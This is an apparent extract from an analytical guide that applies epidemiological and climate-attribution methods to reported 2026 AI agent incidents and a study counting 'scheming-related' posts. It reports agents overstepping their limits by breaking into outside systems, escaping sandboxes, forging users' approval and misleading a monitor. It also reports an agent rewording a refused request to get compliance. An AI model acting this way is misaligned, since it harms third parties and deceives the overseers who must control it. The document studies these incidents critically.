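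The factor in this calculation is the replacement of Sol by Astra, including every difference between them. Astra is more capable, but OpenAI also trained it differently, so the 0.78 cannot be attributed to capability alone. Part of it may also depend on the automated reply to Astra's requests for permission. Astra sometimes took this reply as approval even when, Help Net Security reports, it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. Astra's own requests triggered the reply, so it is not a confounder, but a different reply could have changed the result. If a firm refusal had cut Astra's rate to 12.6%, the fraction would have been 0.5.

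For the same reason, the figure applies only to those test runs, in which AISI had switched off the usual filters and the targets were simulated. A different test by OpenAI had the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Under those conditions, replacing Sol with the newer Astra would have prevented violations. An investigator who applied the 0.78 to an incident in a customer's office would be assuming that the office resembled AISI's test more than OpenAI's.

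### The answer depends on the comparison

"Without the trend" can mean with an older model, with less use or with better safeguards, and each gives its own p₀. In this example, all the figures except the relative risk of 4.6 are invented. A company runs a new model for a million sessions in a year, and on average one session in a million ends in an attack on a real outside system. The event to explain is at least one such attack during the year, which has a probability of 63%.

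| Alternative | Probability of at least one attack | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| An older model with the same use, attacking 1/4.6 as often | 19% | 0.69 |
| The same model with a quarter of the use | 22% | 0.65 |
| The same model and use, with containment that stops 99% of attacks | 1% | 0.98 |

The fractions can add up to more than one, here about 2.3, because each measures the effect of removing one factor while leaving the others in place. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a cause as a set of component causes that together are sufficient to produce the effect. An attack may need a model inclined to attack, an open connection and enough sessions for the two to coincide. Removing any one of these would prevent the attack, so all three can have a fraction near one. The fractions are therefore not shares of blame, as was also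 true of the causes of the Hugging Face breach.

Rothman and Greenland also point out that the strength of one cause depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. Replacing a new model with an older one would prevent many attacks on outside systems if companies often failed to contain their agents, but none if every company contained them perfectly. A model's contribution to real harm can therefore grow without any change in the model, because companies have become careless about containment.

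The answer also depends on how the event is defined, as it did for the 2003 heatwave. For an attack in one particular session, the fraction attributable to the newer model is 0.78, because the older model has a lower attack rate. The fraction attributable to the amount of use is zero, because other sessions do not affect this one. For at least one attack in a year of 10 million sessions, the newer model's fraction falls to 0.12, because even the older model would have an 88% chance of one. A developer could cite 0.12 and a critic 0.78, and both would have calculated correctly. An investigator should therefore state the event and the alternative before giving a number.

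### Rerunning the incident itself

Replays give more direct evidence about a single incident because they start from what actually happened. Anthropic replayed the attack on a public software project from AISI's July incident by restarting Claude Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript. The model began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

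Taken at face value, these percentages give an attributable fraction of at least 0.84 for using Mythos 5 instead of one of the other models. But the replays began from a situation that Mythos 5 had created, so they cover only the last step. Another model might never have reached that point, which would make the true fraction higher, or might have found a different route to an attack, which would make it lower. The replays also compare Mythos 5 only with particular models, so they don't show that newer models in general are worse.

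AISI also used this incident to test the effect of the information the model had. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions, then repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, so p₀ is about equal to p₁ and the attributable fraction for the missing information is close to zero. A clearer notice of this kind would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. However, Mythos 5 still justified its attacks by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated, so the experiment does not show what it would have done if it had believed they were real.

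### The doubled-risk rule

American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. In cases about toxic substances, many lawyers have turned this into a rule that exposure probably caused the claimant's illness if it at least doubles the risk of the disease (a relative risk of two or more). Tortini, a defence lawyer's blog, says that the first edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a 1994 guide for federal judges, connected relative risk with this "50% plus" standard. Defence lawyers quickly adopted the argument because it let them dismiss any claim based on a relative risk below two.

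*Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) confirms that, under the conditions given earlier, the probability of necessity reaches 50% exactly when the relative risk reaches two. Astra's relative risk of 4.6 would meet this threshold, but its interval of 1.4 to 15 includes values below two.

The rule fails when people forget its conditions. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, says that equating the attributable fraction with the probability of causation without qualification is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and that the error has entered judicial precedents and legislation. However, Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists a 1999 ruling in which an appeals court rejected a trial court's "doubling dose" analysis in litigation over the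 Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

Greenland and the epidemiologist James Robins had already proved that the probability of causation can be higher than the relative risk suggests. One reason is that a factor may bring forward an event that would have happened anyway. Suppose an older and a newer AI agent are each tested in ten 30-hour runs and attack in every run, the older after 25 hours and the newer after five. Both attack ten times, so the relative risk is one and the attributable fraction is zero. Yet the newer agent caused every attack to happen 20 hours sooner, which could affect whether staff notice in time.

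Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes that the rule fails when exposure accelerates harm, because epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk within specific periods after exposure. That works for the ten test runs, where a comparison after ten hours would show ten attacks against none, but it works less well when events arrive steadily. If a service would otherwise have ten attacks a month and a new model brings each one forward by a month, most months will still have ten, so comparing those months will not show the model's effect.

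The rule is therefore safer for concluding that a factor mattered than for ruling it out. A relative risk well above two, from a comparison without confounding, supports the claim that a typical event in the group would not have happened without the factor, but a relative risk below two does not show that the factor probably played no part.

### A world without the trend

Climate scientists can estimate p₀ only because they can simulate a climate that never existed. Friederike Otto told the University of Oxford that explaining an event like the Russian heatwave with any confidence takes "not one but a large number of climate models". These estimates are still uncertain. Hannart and colleagues note that researchers typically have 10 to 100 model runs, too few to estimate by counting how often a once-in-several-centuries event occurs. They also note that errors in the models can make the simulated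 effect differ from the real one.

AI researchers can give an older model the same task, while nobody can rerun the Earth without its emissions. But this test changes only the model. If Astra had never existed, customers might have given Sol easier work, kept people in charge of the riskiest jobs or waited for a better model. Companies might also have built different safeguards. The test leaves out these responses, although they are part of what people mean by a trend.

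Climate modellers can check their simulations against more than a century of measured temperatures. To do the same for AI, researchers would have to predict the number of incidents in past months from the models in use, the work people gave them and the safeguards in place, then compare their predictions with complete logs. Developers have not published the records needed for this check, so p₀ for an incident in ordinary use is still largely a matter of judgement.

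## A worked case, the reported fivefold rise in scheming incidents

A trend has to exist before anyone can attribute an incident to it. In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, announced that incidents related to AI "scheming" had increased almost fivefold in five months. The figure comes from *Scheming in the wild*, a study by the Centre's Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs. They built the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI, to collect evidence of AI misbehaviour that people post on the social network X.

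Most earlier evidence of scheming came from laboratories, and critics such as Summerfield and colleagues had argued that laboratory scenarios often push models into it. Evidence from ordinary use avoids that objection, but it depends on what people choose to post.

### What the Observatory counts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Goals are misaligned if they differ from what the system's developers or users intended, and their pursuit is covert if the system conceals its activities, aims or abilities from human oversight. But the Observatory counts "scheming-related" incidents, which need only one of these properties, so a single action that the user did not want can be enough.

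The count therefore includes very different failures. In one case, the coding agent Claude Code deleted a company's live systems, including two and a half years of student submissions. In another, a model refused Claude Code's request to transcribe a video. Claude Code then reworded the request as help for people with hearing impairments, and the model complied. The second case involves deception, but the first may have been a blunder, and a rise in the total could consist largely of blunders. The researchers acknowledge that limited ability may explain the most harmful incidents better than scheming does.

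### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI, include a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contain an image or a link to a shared chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that pass a quick screening by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that score at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts, with instructions to give zero to any post without a transcript or screenshot and to choose the lower score when in doubt. A score of 3 means an ordinary mistake is at least as plausible as scheming. A score of 5 requires clear evidence that makes ordinary explanations less plausible, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. A score of 7 requires behaviour that would concern a sceptical expert.

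Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest qualifying score. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. Because about three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified, slightly better evidence in people's posts could lift many others from 4 to 5. The researchers could test for this by repeating their comparison with only the 182 incidents that scored 6 or more.

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.70 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus at 0.77, the best result among nine models. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 52 posts to choose the model. The sample also mixed examples of each behaviour with posts that showed none, which may be easier to tell apart than posts scoring 4 and 5.

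A sample of 52 can't measure rare errors either. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.2% of the screened posts, those errors would make up about 365 of the 895 accepted posts. But errors could produce the reported rise only if the error rate increased during the five months. At a constant rate, false positives would grow only as fast as the screened posts, which increased 1.7-fold, so removing them would make the rise steeper.

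Merging duplicates mattered because 112 of the accepted posts were about one agent that deleted a user's emails. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that involved the same product and action. The researchers describe a further review of the larger groups as "manual", but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool used.

Some duplicates remained. The study counted five posts about Replit, a coding product, as five incidents, although by its own descriptions two posts covered one deleted database, two covered one erased codebase and the fifth was a round-up. The database seems to be the one whose deletion Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study period. The Observatory therefore dates incidents by when people posted about them, which can be long after the event. Errors this small cannot explain a fivefold rise.

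### A jump near the end

The Observatory recorded 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Subtracting both months from the study's totals gives the figures for the 88 days in between.

| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day | Screened posts per day | Incidents per 1,000 screened posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 | 974 | 2.1 |
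| 13 November 2025 to 8 February 2026 | 314 | 3.6 | 1,123 | 3.2 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 | 1,670 | 6.0 |

Growth was uneven, which the headline comparison doesn't show because it leaves out the middle row. The daily count rose 1.8-fold from the first month to the middle period, then 2.8-fold from there to the last month. If incidents had grown at a steady 47% a month, the rate the researchers fitted to the full 152 days, the middle period would have had about 400 incidents instead of 314.

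Chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The study used a Mann-Whitney test to compare each of the 32 days in the last month with each of the 32 days in the first. The later day had more incidents in about 99% of pairs, counting ties as half (p = 5.2 × 10⁻¹²). A test on the daily averages gave p = 8.7 × 10⁻¹³.

These p-values overstate the certainty because both tests treat the days as independent. A viral story can prompt people to post similar experiences for a week, so the 64 days contain less information than 64 independent days would. If each week counted as one observation, with four weeks on each side, the p-value would still be about 3% even if every week in the later month had a higher count than every week in the earlier one.

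The strength of the study's regression result depends heavily on such assumptions. After allowing for growth in the two kinds of posts used for comparison, the researchers found a rising trend with p = 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. When they also allowed for daily counts that vary more than a Poisson model predicts, p rose to 0.006. The recorded count almost certainly increased, but the evidence is much weaker than the smallest p-values suggest.

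### What the comparison series rule out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the number of incidents with two counts of posts on X. Screened posts grew 1.7-fold between the first and last months. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction, such as an angry emoji, grew about 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. Averaged by day, incidents per screened post rose 2.9-fold (p = 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰) and incidents per negative post rose 3.5-fold (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰).

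Incidents grew much faster than these series. If people had simply posted more about AI, or become more hostile to it, the growth rates should have been about the same, so a larger share of posts must have contained evidence that the scoring model rated as convincing. The comparison does not show why that share rose.

Several changes could have raised the share of posts that qualify. AI systems may have misbehaved more often or more blatantly. Users may also have learned which screenshots persuade others after seeing some stories spread. A shift from chatbots to coding agents would also give users more convincing evidence to post, because an agent's log can show the exact command that deleted a folder.

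Adjusting for the number of screened posts may also overcorrect. Those posts include the incidents themselves and many weaker reports of similar behaviour, so part of their 1.7-fold growth could come from a real rise in misbehaviour. Screenshots of coding agents doing their job properly would make a better comparison, because their number would grow as people used agents more and posted logs more often, but not because agents misbehaved more.

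### More agents with more access

Neither series measures how much people used AI agents. After the comparison with screened posts, a 2.9-fold rise remains. If agent use also grew 2.9-fold in those four months, incidents per session may not have changed.

The spread of OpenClaw makes rapid growth plausible. OpenClaw is an open-source framework that turns a model into a personal agent, which users can connect to their email and other accounts. The researchers date its launch to November 2025, but it drew worldwide attention at the end of January, when Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours.

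Security researchers found only about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, so registrations overstate the number of users. But the timing is consistent with growing agent use contributing to the rise, because Moltbook opened on 28 January, less than two weeks before the start of the month in which incidents jumped. OpenClaw agents also wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and can act while nobody is watching. Each user may therefore give an agent many more chances to fail than someone who asks a chatbot a question.

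The Observatory's records name the products involved, so the researchers could repeat the comparison without OpenClaw. If incidents involving other products rose just as steeply, OpenClaw's popularity would not be the main explanation, although wider use of other agents could still explain the rise.

The Centre's launch statement, reproduced in SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents*, called the trend "striking" and noted that it coincided with a wave of more capable models and frameworks. That coincidence is weak evidence because the study lists about ten releases in five months, so almost any rise would have coincided with some of them. Three new models and OpenClaw came out in November, yet the count grew only modestly over the next 88 days.

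In their study, Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise "could also be a result of increased deployment of AI agents", of heavier use of each agent, or of changes in reporting. They add that their method cannot reliably track how the propensity to scheme changes over time.

### Whether the incidents were genuine

The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertising, role play, deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour, ordinary mistakes and laboratory tests. With these instructions, the model can catch an implausible post but not a well-made fake. The researchers say nobody can doctor a shared chat link, but people can alter a screenshot or leave out what they told the system beforehand. The researchers also looked into the background of some incidents and suggest contacting the people who posted them as a further check.

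The one incident that scored 8 has better support than most. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python software library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice.

Shambaugh described the episode on his blog, and the agent's owner later released its system prompt, which contained its standing instructions. The researchers found that the prompt was not explicitly designed to cause this kind of behaviour. However, the owner may have told the agent more than the prompt contains, so complete logs would be stronger evidence. The researchers class the case as strategic misalignment, one of their "scheming-related" categories. The attack was public, although some posts also described the agent resubmitting its code under another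 persona.

Moltbook shows why the owner's role matters. Agents there seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. OpenClaw agents wake on a regular cycle, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, while one whose owner keeps prompting it should post irregularly. Li used this difference to look for human involvement, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and one above 1 suggested human prompting.

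Li traced six viral phenomena to the first account to post each one. Three of these accounts posted irregularly, one had a mixed pattern and two had posted too little to classify. This evidence is too weak to support Li's conclusion that humans "overwhelmingly" drove the viral stories. About 37% of all the accounts Li could classify posted irregularly, so if four of them were picked at random, at least three would be irregular about 14% of the time.

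After a shutdown of the site, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular posters. This provided some support for the method. Even so, the firmest conclusion is that none of the six phenomena came from a clearly autonomous agent.

A Moltbook manifesto and a programmer's log of a deleted database are different kinds of evidence, and the Observatory's instructions exclude role play about machine consciousness. Staged incidents would also have to become more common to create a false trend. If every incident in the first month was genuine, about 65% of the 319 incidents in the last month would have to be fake for fakes alone to explain why incidents grew faster than screened posts. That seems unlikely, but the check on 52 posts cannot rule it out, because the experts rated the same posts and images as the model.

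### After March

The Centre published new figures on 28 August 2026. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The table shows these figures on the same scale as the study's.

| Period | Incidents per day |
|---|---|
| First month of the study | 2.0 |
| Last month of the study | 10.0 |
| Peak in March 2026 | 10.5 |
| June 2026 | 5.3 |
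| July 2026 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 11.3 |

Incidents nearly doubled from June to July, but mostly because they had fallen by about half since March. The August figure is only 8% above the March peak. If the study's growth of 47% a month had continued, the Observatory would have recorded between 65 and 70 incidents a day by late July. A straight line through the study's first and last months would have given about 20 a day. Both forecasts were far too high, assuming that the Observatory did not change its method.

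The count more likely halved between March and June because agents behaved better, companies added safeguards or users lost interest in posting about failures than because people used agents half as much. If users' interest in posting can have that large an effect, it can also double the count.

Stimulated reporting is an obvious possible explanation for the July rise. The Hugging Face breach became public on 16 July, so the 30 days to 7 August include weeks of heavy publicity about rogue agents. The Observatory's daily counts could help test this explanation, because that publicity can't have started a rise that began well before 16 July.

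The new figures do not settle the question of exposure, because IT之家 gives counts of incidents but no measure of agent use. According to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), the Observatory still relies on posts on X, and software developers posted most of this year's cases. The Observatory therefore considers its figures an underestimate. The total is probably too low, but that doesn't show whether the share of failures that people post has changed.

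The new cases also vary as much as the old ones. In one, an OpenClaw agent removed a gym member from the waiting list for a class so that its user could have a place. In others, agents forged their users' approval, and one faked an instruction to delete a source-code folder by imitating its user's writing style. In a similar case from the original study, Claude wrote itself permission to publish a website and then claimed that the user had sent the message. A separate count of forged approvals would be more informative about scheming than the total.

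Another database, the OECD's AIM, now has an entry about the increase. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is based on coverage of the Observatory's July figures, so a story about more than 300 incidents was added as one more entry.

### Data that would settle the question

AI companies hold the records that could show why the count rose. A developer could take random samples of agent sessions from October 2025 and from February, June and July 2026, run the same detector on all of them, and have people check some of the results. It could then publish the number of flagged sessions per thousand for each product and model version, along with the total number of sessions. It would also need to report what the agents had permission to do.

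| Result | Most likely reason for more incidents on X |
|---|---|
| Flagged sessions per thousand stay level while the number of sessions multiplies | More use |
| The rate rises for a model version that has not changed | Riskier tasks or wider permissions |
| Newer versions have higher rates on similar tasks with the same permissions | Models more prone to the behaviour |
| Sessions and rates stay level, but users post about a larger share of flagged sessions | More reporting |

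For common failures, the samples could be small. Severe overselling of success appeared in 1.8% of the public coding sessions described earlier. At that rate, about 1,000 sessions from each of two periods would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. For a failure that starts at one in 10,000 sessions, the same chance would require about 180,000 sessions from each period. A large developer could search samples of either size, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts after its own breaches.

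## Weigh the evidence together, with the agent incidents of 2026 as the example

Without such samples, anyone who wants to know whether AI agents are getting harder to control has to combine weaker evidence, such as company disclosures, outside investigations and controlled tests. The agent incidents of 2026 are a useful example because the public learned of so many within a few months.

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the main announcements from 21 July to 23 October by the date they became public. The table below puts the events in the order they happened and adds cases from company reports and other news coverage up to late November. The table covers agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Irregular, a startup, runs security tests for all four companies. A dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

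| Event date | Disclosure date | What happened | Setting | Stated cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | September | Anthropic: an early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | Test, Irregular | Accidental internet access | Model read a user's personal information |
| April to July | 30 July | Anthropic: Opus 4.7 broke into a real company | Test, Irregular | Accidental internet access | User data downloaded, records deleted |
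| April to July | 30 July | Anthropic: Mythos 5 released harmful software | Test, Irregular | Accidental internet access | Software ran on 15 outside systems |
| April to July | 30 July | Anthropic: a research model broke into a company's application | Test, Irregular | Accidental internet access | Unauthorised access |
| May | 18 September | Google: Gemini got into three companies' systems | Test, Irregular | Accidental internet access | None, according to Google |
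| By late July | 4 August | OpenAI: a model broke into a real website | Test, Irregular | Accidental internet access | Access to the site's data |
| By late July | 5 August | Meta: a model broke into another company | Test, Irregular | Accidental internet access | – |
| May | 4 September | OpenAI: agents left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki | Training or test | Agents wanted to share work on tasks | Unwanted posts, impersonation |
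| May | By late September | OpenAI: agents broke into RubyGems, a service for sharing code | – | – | – |
| 28 May and 9 June | 28 September | Suspected OpenAI agents tried to break into Library and Archives Canada | – | – | None found |
| 18 June | 24 September | OpenAI: an agent got into an Australian health statistics site | – | – | No personal data accessed |
| – | 25 September | OpenAI: agents visited or probed US government sites | Training or test | – | No break-in found by OpenAI |
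| 11–13 July | 16 July | OpenAI: agents broke into Hugging Face | Test | Escape from a sandbox during a hard task | Some private data and credentials exposed |
| By 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI: a research model left its sandbox to post work publicly | Internal use | – | – |
| 18 July | 9 October | Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip about a murder | Practice tasks on live websites | – | Site marked the tip as spam |
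| 25–28 July | 4 August | Anthropic and OpenAI: agents acted against real people and services | Test, AISI | Open internet access with unclear limits | None found |
| – | By late October | Anthropic: a model submitted a real government form | Test | Practice form unavailable | – |
| October | 25 October | Anthropic: Claude got past a paywall to Georgia voter totals | Internal use | – | No individual voter records accessed |
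| 20 October | 16 November | Google model: about 40 Gemini agents probed Epoch AI's website | Test, Trajectory Labs | Impossible task with orders never to stop | – |
| A few weeks before disclosure | 18 November | OpenAI: an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email to an outsider | Training | Possibly a side effect of security training | None, scripts never ran |
| – | Late November | Meta: Muse read private Signal messages | Product | – | Loss of privacy |

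The Hugging Face row includes the escapes at OpenAI in May and June that preceded the breach. The table omits six reports on model behaviour that OpenAI published together in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that they were the first under a new disclosure framework, so a change of policy explains why they appeared together.

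Some rows are uncertain. Transluce, the research group that found the Canadian attempts, could not confidently link them to OpenAI. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the research organisation Epoch AI could not confirm which model had probed its site and had to rely on the account of Trajectory Labs, which ran the experiment. Mint cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's agents hacked American government sites, but OpenAI says the agents accessed public information and that it found no break-in.

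### When the incidents happened

Disclosure dates make the incidents look like a more sudden outbreak than they were. Of the cases with a known disclosure date, none became public before July and 15 did between July and September. At least seven of those 15 had happened before July. In September, the public learned of an Anthropic breach from January, a Google one from May and an OpenAI one from June.

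None of the events with a known date falls in August or September. That lull may be partly real, because Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, but it may also reflect late disclosure. The false police tip took 83 days to become public and the Australian break-in took 98, so some events from those two months may still be unknown.

The Associated Press timeline has an entry for 23 October, when Anthropic published its review of the attack on a public software project during AISI's tests. The attack happened in July, and AISI had reported it in August. Anyone counting incidents by the timeline's dates would wrongly record one in October.

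Disclosure dates can also make a behaviour look newer than it is. An early version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, yet The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) argued on 5 August that models had recently gone rogue in ways that were impossible six months earlier. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that began with a risk report for February and March, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The Star's claim fits the scale of the Hugging Face attack better, since no earlier case in the table involved hundreds of agents attacking together.

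The table may also miss most of the incidents at OpenAI. California sued the company in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Most had never been public, according to Inc. Russia's account of the suit. The table has ten cases that involve OpenAI or suspected OpenAI agents. The 80 figure is an allegation, and the state may count incidents differently, but if it is roughly right, the dates of the missing incidents could change any pattern in the table.

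### Counting causes instead of cases

Seven of the 21 cases came from Irregular's misconfigured tests, in which models from all four developers broke into real systems. Irregular confirmed that the breaches were all part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the public heard about the breaches in instalments over seven weeks. Google's three came out last, and the company confirmed them only after a newspaper asked. It had not thought they warranted disclosure because they did no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. The OECD's AIM put the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breaches into a single August entry,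 *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), but Anthropic's also have the separate September entry described earlier.

Irregular has an interest in describing one issue rather than a series of breaches. The Record noted that Irregular did not say in its public account how many incidents had occurred.

Some of OpenAI's cases may also share a cause. Its agents first reached the internet through an internal software store on 26 May, and the dated cases on outside sites followed in the same weeks or soon after. There is less reason to group the wiki, RubyGems, Canada, Australia, US government and Hugging Face cases together than to group Irregular's, because the agents may have reached the internet by different routes.

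The next table dates each group by its earliest known event.

| How the cases are counted | Total | January–June | July–November | Date unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each case, by disclosure date | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Each case, by event date | 21 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Irregular's cases as one | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| OpenAI's six internet cases as one as well | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The jump from none to 20 disappears when the count uses event dates. In the last row, five of the seven dated groups fall in the later period, which covers about five of the eleven months. If nothing had changed, at least five of the seven would fall there by chance about 16% of the time. That calculation doesn't account for growing use of agents or for the more thorough searches that began in July. The table therefore gives little evidence of an acceleration, but seven groups are too few to rule one out.

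Grouping incidents by cause is useful for counting causes but loses information about the models. Irregular's misconfiguration gave each model an opening, and the models responded differently. Opus 4.7 carried on, while Gemini, according to Google, stopped once it recognised that it was in a real system. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but when Anthropic reran the case from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most reruns. A single run in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence that it usually would.

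### Security lapses, a capability threshold or loss of control

Industry critics cited by the Associated Press blame many of the incidents on security lapses at the companies. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because the word treats software like a person and hides other problems, including OpenAI's long silence about the wiki. The case for blaming lapses is strong. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, examined the Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI cases in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In all of them, somebody had switched off some safety filters, nobody was monitoring in real time, and agents had a route to the internet. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented its breaches.

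But lapses cannot explain why the models responded differently to the same misconfiguration. In July, Anthropic called its first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further experiments, it found two faults in the models. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. A badly isolated test also doesn't explain why Claude went past a paywall during an internal statistics project. Better isolation would have prevented many of the breaches, including all seven at Irregular, but the evidence does not support the claim that the models behaved acceptably.

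The Institute for Security and Technology also asked whether similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic meant that leading models had crossed a shared capability threshold. The best evidence that they had is OpenAI's statement that earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacle in the sandbox. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra made more unrequested attacks than its predecessors, which is further evidence.

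The timing of the four developers' disclosures adds less support than it seems to, because they came close together partly through a shared contractor. Irregular's cases did not require unusual skill, and Anthropic's models used basic methods such as trying weak passwords. In Anthropic's simulations, its newest models attacked less often than Mythos 5, which suggests that this behaviour depends on training as well as capability. Models also had more opportunities to cause incidents, because Anthropic began cybersecurity tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added many since. The Hugging Face breach showed that more capable models can persist and reach further, but the evidence does not identify a common threshold.

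Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the strongest claim. He told a summit in November that significant loss-of-control events were already happening and that OpenAI had lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also reports that a UN scientific panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

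OpenAI's agents met that definition for a time. They found a new way out a day after the company resumed testing, and OpenAI didn't connect them with the breach until about a week after it started. The evidence for a lasting loss of control is much weaker. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting it, and agents didn't effectively disable monitoring or erase the logs in any of the 44 cases on METR's list. Detection is not guaranteed, however, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning would have persuaded one of its monitors that the real attack was a simulation. Temporary losses of control over particular systems have happened, but this doesn't show that they are becoming more common. Counting these incidents also cannot test Russell's larger concern, which is about future systems more powerful than people.

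### Agreement between sources with different biases

When two sources agree, the second adds little evidence if the same bias could have affected both. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more incidents in July, and companies disclosed more from July onwards. Publicity about the Hugging Face breach could explain both increases. A newspaper report that only repeated the companies' disclosures would add no further evidence.

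Agreement between sources is more convincing when they would tend to err in different ways. OpenAI could play down its own failures, METR and Redwood Research saw only a selection of records, and AISI used an artificial test. All three still found agents exceeding their limits during difficult tasks without anyone asking them to. The same error is less likely to have affected all three, so this finding deserves far more confidence than the claim of a rise.

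OpenAI recommended a similar combination in December. Fixed tests can be used to compare generations of models, monitoring shows how models behave in real work, and searches by adversarial AI agents can uncover faults that the other methods miss. These searches do not show how often the faults occur in practice.

The analyst should also check numbers against the first-hand account. The Institute for Security and Technology attributed 15 of 17 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The total was 19, according to both OpenAI and AISI, so the Institute seems to have subtracted GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions twice. The mistake is minor here, but errors like it could create a false rise or fall in a data series built from second-hand totals.

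Before settling on a verdict, the analyst should write down what would change it:

- **Security lapses:** agents keep trying to leave correctly isolated tests as often as before. The fault would then lie more with the models than this reading allows.
- **Capability threshold:** several developers rerun the misconfigured tests with older and newer models, and the attacks begin at a similar level of capability in each company's series.
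- **Loss of control:** an agent keeps operating after its developer has noticed it and made a serious attempt to shut it down.
- **No demonstrated acceleration:** equally thorough searches of logs from both halves of the year find a clear rise per session.

### Wording that matches the evidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses fixed terms for uncertainty in its assessments. It rates its confidence in a finding on five levels, from very low to very high, according to the quality of the evidence and how well the evidence agrees. When it can estimate a probability, it uses "likely" for at least 66%, "very likely" for at least 90% and "virtually certain" for at least 99%.

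Many clinical guidelines use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials normally start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, imprecise or inconsistent results, indirect evidence and selective publication. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. By a common convention, reviewers write that a treatment "reduces" deaths when certainty is high, "probably reduces" them when it is moderate and "may reduce" them when it is low. When certainty is very low, they write that the evidence is very uncertain.

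The same discipline works for AI incidents. Here is one finding at three strengths.

| Wording | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
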